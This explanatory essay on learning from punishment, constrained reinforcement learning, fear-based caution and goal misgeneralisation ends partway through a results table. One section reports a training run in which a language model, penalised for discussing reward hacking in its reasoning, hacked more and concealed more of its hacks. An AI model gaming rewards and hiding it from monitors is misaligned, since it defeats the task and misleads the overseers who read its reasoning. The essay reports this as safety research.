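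Part of the difference may be that "right" gives the learner more information. With five choices, "right" identifies the answer, while "wrong" eliminates only one choice and raises the chance of guessing correctly next time from 20% to 25%. A language model with good prior knowledge learns more from "wrong". If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 30%, ruling out the wrong answer raises the right one to 75%. Thorndike's retreat also went too far as a general rule, because a shock does teach a rat to stay on its platform.

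Some learning methods, such as GRPO for language models, remove the difference between reward and punishment by comparing each result with an average. Suppose two of eight attempts are safe and six are harmful. If safe attempts score 1 and harmful ones 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each safe attempt and −0.58 for each harmful one. Scoring safe attempts 0 and harmful ones −1 gives exactly the same results. If all eight attempts are equally harmful, however, each one gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

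People seem to make a similar adjustment. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri et al., 2015), volunteers chose between two symbols at a time. In some pairs, one symbol won half a euro 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost half a euro at those rates. They learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win money, which is hard to explain if avoiding a loss counts as zero. The same puzzle arises with animals that avoid shocks.

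The adjustment caused mistakes when the experimenters mixed the pairs. People tended to prefer the better losing symbol to the worse winning one, especially if they had also seen the results of the symbols they didn't choose. The losing symbol cost 12.5 cents per choice on average, but its pair lost 25 cents on average, so it looked good by comparison. The winning symbol earned 12.5 cents in a pair that earned 25 cents on average, so it looked bad.

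### Bad impressions that last

An agent that avoids whatever has gone badly gets no further evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. If an agent overrates an option, it keeps choosing it and corrects the mistake, but if it underrates the option, it stops choosing it and the mistake lasts. Denrell and March showed that this biases learners against risky or new options, even if they have no dislike of risk.

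The bias appears even when the agent tries an option less often without giving it up. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gave the example of a learner that tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. Suppose the true average is 0. After a lucky start that averages +1, the ten extra trials lower the expected overall average to about 0.17. After an unlucky start that averages −1, the single extra trial raises it only to about −0.67. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end with an average below zero. More variable results make the bias larger.

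Better reasoning doesn't remove the effect completely. Denrell proved that when learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their estimates are right on average, but under standard assumptions most learners still underestimate an option if they sample it less after a bad start.

A robot that learns from a fallible supervisor takes longer to correct a mistaken punishment than a mistaken reward. If it is wrongly punished for using a safe corridor, it may never go back and learn that the corridor is safe, whereas a robot wrongly rewarded for approaching a wet floor will return and eventually slip. The mistaken reward is the better error if slipping does little damage. Near an open stairwell, it is much worse than a mistaken punishment, because the robot would have to fall to correct its belief.

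According to Denrell and March, slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias. But it also keeps the agent choosing options that really are bad.

Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested whether false impressions last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. The experimenters chose the bag for the first 16 draws, 12 from one and 4 from the other, which tends to make people link the more common result with the bag they see more often. Participants then chose freely. The false preference didn't last in an experiment where each ball either won points or did nothing, but there were signs that it did last in another where each ball either brought a loss or did nothing. Vanlooy and colleagues suggested that when an expected loss doesn't come, people are more likely to credit their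 own choice. Comparing two separate experiments gives weaker evidence than testing both conditions in one.

Missing information only partly explains why people are slow to give an option another chance. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, some participants saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. They still made the better choice less often when an option was getting better (52% of the time) than when it was getting worse (64%). The gap was wider among participants who saw only the results of the option they chose, at 44% against 67%.

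### Punishing a visible sign of misconduct

Sometimes the trainer can't see the harm itself and punishes a sign of it instead. Google did this by accident while training a language model, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The company meant to penalise *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. But the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, so the model could lose points for discussing a shortcut there.

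Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459.

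The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Only the second let it keep the points the shortcuts earned. About one hack in nine was already silent, so the model didn't have to discover silent hacking. In the softmax example, punishing the first action made the other two more likely, whether or not they were safer. Here, punishing open hacking left silent hacking available, and it still earned the full reward.

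In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because a model can learn more shortcuts during training anyway. Even if the amount of hacking had stayed the same, anyone checking the model's reasoning for it would have missed a larger share. Google cited this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

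## Should harm be counted separately from reward?

The delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for each delivery and a penalty of 100 for each fall. If somebody repairs it after each fall, and a shortcut beside the stairwell lets it make eleven extra deliveries per fall, it gets more total reward by taking the shortcut. A larger penalty only raises the number of extra deliveries needed to outweigh a fall. The alternative is to count harm separately from reward and limit how much harm is allowed.

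OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car makes the most money by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the designers count collisions separately from earnings, they choose an acceptable collision rate, and the learning algorithm adjusts the fine until the car keeps to that rate.

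### A budget for harm

The usual mathematical form is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a *cost*, which measures harm apart from reward, and a *cost budget* d, which is the most harm the designers allow:

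maximise expected return, provided that expected total cost ≤ d

Adding a constant to every reward, which can change how a learner explores, leaves the cost account as it was.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The fast one passes the stairwell and earns 10 at an expected cost of 0.1. The slow one earns 6 at no cost. The budget allows an average cost of 0.05 per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p on average, at an average cost of 0.1p. The budget therefore limits p to one half, and the best policy is to choose the route by tossing a coin before each trip, which earns 8 on average.

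Many algorithms find such a policy with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that they subtract from the reward for each unit of cost. The fast route then scores 10 − 0.1 × λ and the slow one 6, so the two are equal when λ is 40. This is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 would let the robot take the fast route on 60% of trips and earn 0.4 more reward, which is 40 × 0.01.

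If the designers fixed the penalty at 39, the robot would always take the fast route and use twice its budget. At 41 it would always take the slow one. At exactly 40 it would have no preference, so even the correct penalty wouldn't make it split its trips evenly.

The algorithms therefore keep adjusting the price:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − budget), but never below zero

With a step size of 120 and a starting penalty weight of 0, each round on the fast route raises the weight by 6. The robot exceeds its harm budget for seven rounds, switches to the slow route when the weight reaches 42, returns to the fast one at 36, and alternates from then on. Its average harm approaches the budget in the long run, but the excess harm from the first seven rounds has already happened.

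### What an average allows

The coin toss is a sensible policy if a cost of 1 stands for a scraped door frame, but not if it stands for a fall that destroys the robot. If each fast trip has a 10% chance of such a fall, a robot that tosses a coin before each trip has a 5% chance of falling on that trip and a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred trips. A limit on average harm allows this because the slow trips offset the fast ones, each of which carries twice the budgeted risk. The robot also has no incentive to stay well below its budget if using the rest earns more reward.

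*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, describes several stricter limits from earlier work. One is a limit on the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth of trips. Other researchers have limited the expected cost at each step or in each state, which stops a robot from offsetting a high expected cost at the stairs with low costs in safe corridors.

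Here is what three kinds of limit allow if each is set at 0.05:

| What the limit applies to | Share of trips on the fast route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over all trips | 50% | 8 |
| Average cost over the worst tenth of trips (CVaR) | 5% | 6.2 |
| Expected cost of each action the robot takes | 0% | 6 |

Ray and colleagues described one version of the last limit that averages over the policy's possible actions in a state, so it would still allow the coin toss. To rule the coin toss out, the limit has to apply to the route the robot actually picks.

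CVaR limits still allow some gambling, and they depend on data about rare events. After 1,000 trips, the worst 1% is only ten trips. If a fall happens on average once in 10,000 trips, there is about a 90% chance that the robot hasn't fallen in its first 1,000, in which case its records will make the route look safe.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A method that adjusts its penalty on cost gradually may exceed the cost limit for much of its training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that aims to keep every policy within the limit or close to it, including those the agent uses while learning. At each update, CPO uses recent experience to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit, recalculating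 the penalty each time. The changes must be small because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable for a very different policy.

For an idealised version of the update, they proved that

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so with these numbers the guarantee rules out nothing and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

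In the experiments, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a circle that lay partly outside a safe zone, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept harm close to the limit. A method that gradually adjusted its penalty weight for harm often overshot or undershot the limit. With a four-legged robot, this second method roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and harm rose faster than the penalty weight did. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

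Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot collected rewards but did a great deal of harm. With a penalty of 5, it avoided harm but never learned to collect rewards.

### Safety Gym and what followed

Safety Gym tested such methods on harder tasks. In its 18 constrained environments, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, fragile vases and moving obstacles, and the layout changes every episode. A robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

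Ray and colleagues compared each method with ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. With an adjustable penalty for costs, PPO earned only 24% of the original reward, but it exceeded the cost limit by less than 3% of the original amount. CPO earned 78% of the reward, and its excess cost was 59% of the original. This contradicted the 2017 result, even though Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors. They also noted that they had tuned the methods by hand and left out a failure predictor used in the original experiments.

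Even a perfect score would have involved a lot of harm. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a robot that spent exactly its budget in each would have done something unsafe on 250,000 steps. Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the average cost over the whole of training as well as the safety of the final policy. They pointed out that standard methods that don't store past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events in order to learn about them. (Some methods try to keep to the limit throughout learning by using extra knowledge.)

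Later tests have mostly used the same kind of limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two older methods earned higher rewards in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, but never found a policy that stayed within a limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the limit to 0 for the methods it compared, which is closer to what preventing a catastrophe requires.

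The broadest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, and called the final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. These are some of the results:

| How the method treats cost | Tasks where it was safe | Tasks where it earned the most of any safe method (of 24) |
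|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (PPO) | 12% | 2 |
| Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 |
| Adjusts a price (PPO-Lagrangian) | 96% | 2 |
| Limits each policy update (FOCOPS) | 83% | 6 |
| Raises a penalty after violations (P3O) | 71% | 8 |

Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward worked in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. Adjusting the size of the penalty was the most reliable way to stay within the limit, but it seldom earned the most reward. The ranking by reward is fragile, though. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general training setting in a block-pushing task, the rewards of three methods rose from about 30 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

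All these results come from agents that received readings of their own position and surroundings. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks, not even those that ignored harm. In the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and still didn't reliably stay within the limit.

### A fear system that learns only from punishment

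Animals may also keep a separate account of harm. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, modelled an agent with two learning systems. An *instrumental* system learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments combined. A *Pavlovian* fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each situation, and makes withdrawal more attractive there:

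- strength of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) × its learned value + ω × expected punishment
- strength of any other action = (1 − ω) × its learned value

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of fear. Suppose going forward has a learned value of 0.5, withdrawing has 0.2, and the expected punishment is 0.4. Going forward is stronger when ω is 0.1 (0.45 to 0.22), but withdrawing is stronger when ω is 0.5 (0.30 to 0.25). The agent usually takes the stronger action but sometimes picks another.

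The weight ω can also vary with uncertainty. In the flexible version, ω rises and falls with a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, whether results were better or worse than expected. The agent is therefore most cautious when its predictions have been far off, and becomes less cautious as they improve.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where the agent had to reach a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten randomly slipped sideways. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, added up its pain and steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

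Agents with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.5 suffered less pain than one without fear, but the stronger the fear, the more steps they needed. The agent at 0.9 did badly on both pain and steps because it avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal, and the episode didn't end until it got there. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

The flexible weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because the accidental sideways moves kept producing errors. The running average doesn't separate uncertainty that more data would remove from permanent randomness, so an agent that uses it may stay cautious in a place it already knows well.

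In a second simulation, an agent could go left for a reward of 0.1, or right for a reward of 1 behind painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear chose each side about equally often. Agents with more fear were less likely to discover the value of the right-hand side and favoured the small, painless reward. Fear protected them from pain, but because the larger reward couldn't erase their memory of it, they also passed up a slightly better option.

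Mahajan and colleagues also gave the agents a head start by training their withdrawal moves in the same grid, using only punishments, to stand in for evolution. They tuned the flexible weight separately for each environment and said only that suitable settings exist. Expected punishment starts at zero, and an agent has to be hurt before that value can rise, so the model explains how an animal might avoid repeating a harm more than how it avoids the first one.

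### Does human caution follow uncertainty?

To look for the same pattern in people, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 healthy volunteers in a virtual sea. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed to one of four colours, and the volunteer either touched it or drew a hand back. For one colour the right choice was to touch, and for another it was to withdraw. The right choice avoided a painful electric shock 80% of the time, and the wrong choice usually brought one. During the first half of the experiment, the other two colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the volunteer did. After that, they followed the same rules as the first two.

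Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from always making the right choice. But direct measures of a bias towards withdrawal, in choices and reaction times, showed no statistically significant effect. The researchers argued that these measures were too noisy, partly because they could not separate fearful withdrawal from random exploration.

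The evidence for a flexible fear system is that a model in which the weight of fear rose and fell with uncertainty predicted choices better than one with a fixed weight. It also did better when the models had to predict both choices and reaction times. However, the largest single improvement came from adding a simple preference for touching, unrelated to fear.

Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment, so volunteers might have become less inclined to withdraw because they got used to the task or the shocks. The flexible model could have captured that change rather than an effect of uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues said a stricter test would make some colours less predictable in the second half. They also recorded brain activity and sweating, which might have provided independent evidence of fear, but movement made the recordings too noisy to use.

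### When fear doesn't fade

According to Lloyd and Dayan, automatic responses often override learned choices when the two compete directly. Yamamori and Robinson reported that this conflict impairs learning more in people with pathological anxiety, especially under threat of shock, and that researchers think it contributes to their excessive avoidance. In the grid, the agent with a fixed weight of 0.9 had a similar problem because it avoided pain at the expense of its goal.

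Mahajan and colleagues suggested that the problem in anxiety and chronic pain may be how the weight changes. A person may start with a normal amount of fear but fail to reduce it as a situation becomes predictable. For example, someone who stops moving after an injury never discovers that moving no longer hurts. If this is right, treatment should help people tell what they can control from what they can't, instead of reducing fear in general.

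Other findings fit the general idea. Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, found that people with more severe anxiety were slower to learn that a cue was safe and to lose their fear once a threat had ended. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* reports a stronger Pavlovian bias in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But these results don't specifically support a flexible weight, because a fixed but excessive bias, or slow learning about safety, could produce the same avoidance.

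Aversive Pavlovian bias seems to change with treatment. In *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement*, patients had behavioural activation, a therapy that encourages people to resume rewarding activities. Their bias fell early in treatment, and this drop statistically accounted for part of their later recovery of pleasure. The study's outcome measure was loss of pleasure, so this is only indirect evidence about avoidance.

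### Would a well-chosen penalty do the same?

One can object that separate accounts are unnecessary. In the two-route example, a penalty of 40 per unit of cost makes the coin toss as good as any other policy, and an algorithm that adjusts the penalty searches for that number. Mahajan and colleagues similarly conceded that a single system in the brain that was more sensitive to punishment might behave much like their two systems, and they didn't claim that a separate fear system is necessary. Their experiment didn't settle the matter, because none of the models they fitted to the volunteers' choices included a separate sensitivity to punishment.

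The practical argument for a separate limit on harm is that penalties are hard to tune. Designers can often say how many collisions they would accept, but they can't work out in advance which penalty will produce that number. The right penalty also changes as the agent learns, as it did when the four-legged robot discovered how to run. And a robot that moves to another building with a faster shortcut would need a new penalty, while its collision limit could stay the same. This is a good reason to let an algorithm set the penalty, but only for convenience, because the robot still trades harm for reward.

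Some harms shouldn't be accepted in exchange for any amount of reward. Counting them separately doesn't ensure this, since the robot with a budget of 0.05 still falls once every twenty trips on average. An enormous penalty doesn't work well either. If every action carries some tiny risk, a large enough penalty keeps the robot at its charging point permanently. A limit on the risk of each action, such as one in a million, forbids the fast route while still letting the robot work. The designers have to decide what risk is acceptable, but no number of extra deliveries can then justify exceeding it.

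Someone also has to define the harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that constraints only move this difficulty from the reward to the cost, where a mistake could be just as dangerous. They replied that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards, and that a cost is more likely to be reusable. A reward for assembling one product gives a robot little guidance on assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs, provided the robot can recognise a person in an unfamiliar factory.

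## How far does caution learned in one situation carry over to new ones?

A delivery robot that has fallen down one stairwell should stay out of others, even if they have carpeted steps or a different railing. But it shouldn't start avoiding every corridor with a railing. Applying a lesson from one situation to others is called *generalisation*. An agent's caution can spread too far or not far enough, depending on which situations the agent treats as similar.

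### Shepard's law

Suppose an animal learns that a shock follows a tone of a certain pitch, and then hears other tones. Its fear is usually strongest at the trained pitch and weakens as the pitch gets higher or lower, so a graph of fear against pitch is roughly bell-shaped. Psychologists call this curve a *generalisation gradient*.

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for its shape. He rescaled the gradients by *psychological distance*, which measures how different two things seem to the learner, not how much they differ physically. According to *Is Generalization General?*, this produced the same curve for different kinds of stimulus and different species:

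share of the response that carries over = e^(−λ × distance)

The number λ sets how quickly the response falls with distance. If λ is 1, 37% of the response carries over to something at distance 1, 14% at distance 2 and 5% at distance 3. Honeybees searching for food near a landmark also followed this curve, according to *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explained why a sensible learner would behave like this. A bird that gets sick from a berry can infer that the berry belongs to some poisonous kind, but it doesn't know how varied that kind is. Suppose berries differ only in width, and the poisonous kind is equally likely to span a range of 1, 2 or 4 mm, with the eaten berry equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A berry 1 mm wider than the eaten one has no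 chance of belonging to the poisonous kind if the range is 1 mm, a 50% chance if it is 2 mm and a 75% chance if it is 4 mm, which averages 42%. The average drops to 17% for a berry 2 mm wider and 8% for one 3 mm wider, so the chance falls steeply and then levels off. Shepard showed that almost any reasonable assumption about the sizes of the ranges gives a nearly exponential curve.

Further experience sharpens the gradient. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network that learned to respond to the tenth and twelfth of 20 stimuli arranged in a row. After the ninth went unrewarded, the response dropped sharply between the ninth and tenth. A harmless example close to a dangerous one is therefore especially useful for showing the learner where the danger ends.

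### When fear spreads too far

People with anxiety disorders often generalise fear more widely. *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* reports that healthy people's fear falls steeply as a stimulus becomes less like the one that signalled danger, while fear falls more gradually in patients with panic disorder or generalised anxiety disorder. In Shepard's formula, a more gradual fall would mean a smaller λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the response at distance 4 from 2% to 14%.

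*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) combined 16 studies and found that fear generalised significantly more in 439 participants with anxiety-related problems than in 428 others. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the plan for a study that will follow people over time, describes the difference as modest but consistent across meta-analyses. Such a study is needed because comparing patients with healthy people can't show whether wide generalisation leads to anxiety or results from it.

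A wide gradient can also have more than one cause. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* points out that most studies measure only the physical distance between stimuli. Somebody who can't tell two circles apart will fear both, even if they generalise very little between things that look different to them. Better perception might then help. In the *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* experiment, practice at telling stimuli apart reduced needless avoidance.

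### Scenes that look alike

Shepard thought natural selection had shaped psychological distance to reflect what matters to an animal, but a robot's measure of distance may have little to do with danger. Suppose a robot's camera takes pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. If the corridor lights are dimmed and every pixel changes by 0.1, the straight-line distance between the two pictures is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. If a floor panel is removed instead and only 50 pixels change, each by 0.8, the distance is 0.8 × √50, or about 5.7. By this measure, the corridor with a hole in the floor is more like the original than the dimmer corridor is.

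A neural network compares situations using features that helped it during training, rather than raw pixels. If every training corridor had a complete floor, the network may not have learned to detect holes, and it may treat a corridor with a hole as close to a safe one. This is a practical problem for the Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast results can change with distance, because the results in those two corridors can be very different.

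*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets later. A shift that looks small can have large effects. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes even one changed cell in a simple grid as a major shift if the agent has trained on only one layout.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot in an unfamiliar building might bump into walls and get nowhere, which is a failure of capability. It might also drive well but go to the wrong place. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues something its designers didn't intend.

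Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

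Caution can go wrong in the same way. If every stairwell in training has yellow tape in front of it, a robot may learn to avoid yellow tape, and will then drive into a stairwell that has none. Improving its driving skills won't prevent this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a more accurate model of the world can even make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

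The feature an agent will learn to follow is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to find either one object or two in sequence, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

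Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the goals in the two stages shared a feature, the agent learned to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. If harms work the same way, a robot that already avoids yellow tape might learn little about the drop behind it, even from further falls. This is a guess, because the agents in the experiment learned to seek objects, not to avoid them.

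Choosing the training situations more carefully may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training on random levels with methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, such as a level with the coin in an odd place. These methods were more robust than random selection, though they didn't always find the policy they should in theory.

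### Safe in training, unsafe in new places

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied an easier problem, in which the agents had already encountered the danger. The researchers trained them in simulated five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. In the harder version, it saw only the squares around it and had to move to see more. The researchers treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

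During training, the agents could fall into the lava as many times as they needed to learn to avoid it. But even agents that performed perfectly on their training grids entered the lava in new ones. The standard learner, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, still did so after training on 1,000 different grids. Earlier researchers had achieved perfect results in similar grids by training on 10,000, but they hadn't studied safety or what happens when training grids are scarce.

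Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an *ensemble* of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting values. The agent averaged their estimates before acting. In one new grid, a single network's estimates would have sent the agent left into the lava, but the average of the nine led it to a safe move. The other remedy was a *blocker*, a separate network trained on past records to predict which moves end in lava. If the predicted danger of the agent's preferred move was too high, the agent tried its next choice, and if no move passed, the episode ended.

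Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard learner, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

The researchers then trained five agents on a simplified CoinRun with lava pits, using 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the agents made no significant difference to how often catastrophes occurred, apart from a slight improvement with ten levels. Kenton and colleagues suspected that timing was the reason. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later. It can't change course in mid-air, so a blocker that recognises only the last step before a catastrophe acts too late to prevent it.

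They also tested whether the agent could call for help in time. Its alarm combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with their *standard deviation*, a measure of how much they disagreed. With ten training levels, including disagreement made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the catastrophe was up to ten steps away, which would leave more time to respond, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

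### Learning when to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to become cautious without being told which situations were unsafe. During training, the agent saw handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten of them named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always gave 0.25. After training, they showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters.

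The most cautious version of the agent repeatedly drew 20 networks from a pool of 2,000 trained to predict rewards, and improved its policy against the one that predicted the lowest reward for that policy. For example, suppose three networks are given a picture of a boot. They predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for answering "seven", and all predict 0.25 for asking for help. The average for "seven" is 0.33, so an agent that went by the average would give that answer. A cautious agent goes by the worst prediction, which is 0, and asks for help instead.

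This disagreement reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that more data would remove.

When the agent could prepare for the worst network on each picture separately, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for an agent that relied on a single network. It asked for help on only 2% of new digits, so it had not become cautious about everything new. When it had to prepare for the worst network over all the pictures at once, it asked for help on only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters.

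In a driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training and later appeared on the road. The ordinary agents kept driving at nearly full speed. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would be as bad as hitting one in a ditch.

The agent could learn caution only because it had experience of a reliably safe action. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, the agent had too little data to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward, and its caution disappeared. They also assumed that the agent knew exactly how its actions would move it and was uncertain only about the rewards, but a robot that has never driven on ice doesn't know how its actions will move it there.

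### When every network is wrong

The cautious agent didn't ask for help with letters such as O, S and Z. These look like 0, 5 and 2, so the networks predicted the same digit. Their agreement showed only that the image resembled the digits they were trained on.

An ensemble protects an agent well if its networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine networks is wrong about a situation 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is wrong is about 1 in 1,100. But if they all learned the same mistake from the same data, the chance is still 10%, and the networks don't disagree, so the agent gets no warning.

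Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that shared mistakes are a real risk. In each of their experiments, agents trained from different random starting points learned the same wrong goal. If five CoinRun agents have all learned to run right, they will all run past the coin, and comparing their actions won't reveal the mistake. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help, but training on levels with the coin in different places might, because the coin would no longer always mark the end of the level.

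### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The gap between training and new situations remains in recent tests that use more realistic tasks and algorithms designed to keep harm below a set limit. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight such algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and then tested it on nine others, whose bodies handled sugar and insulin differently.

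Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range between 83% and 89% of the time. With new patients, their results fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and none of the seven met the 80% target. CPO, which is designed to stay within its limit at every update, fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth algorithm did badly with all patients. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and the experiment doesn't show how many training patients would have been enough to meet the target with new ones.

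In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argued that better training may not be enough to make caution carry over to new tasks, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than ordinary competence does. Suppose a robot's destination moves one metre to the left. The shortest route hardly changes, but the safe route may have to switch to the other side of a stairwell. For a simple class of control problems, they proved that the best safe controller can change far more sharply from task to task than the best controller that ignores safety.

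They then trained a network to copy a teacher that flew a simulated drone to various targets. These are the average copying errors:

| What the teacher does | Targets seen in training | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Prepares for the worst disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |

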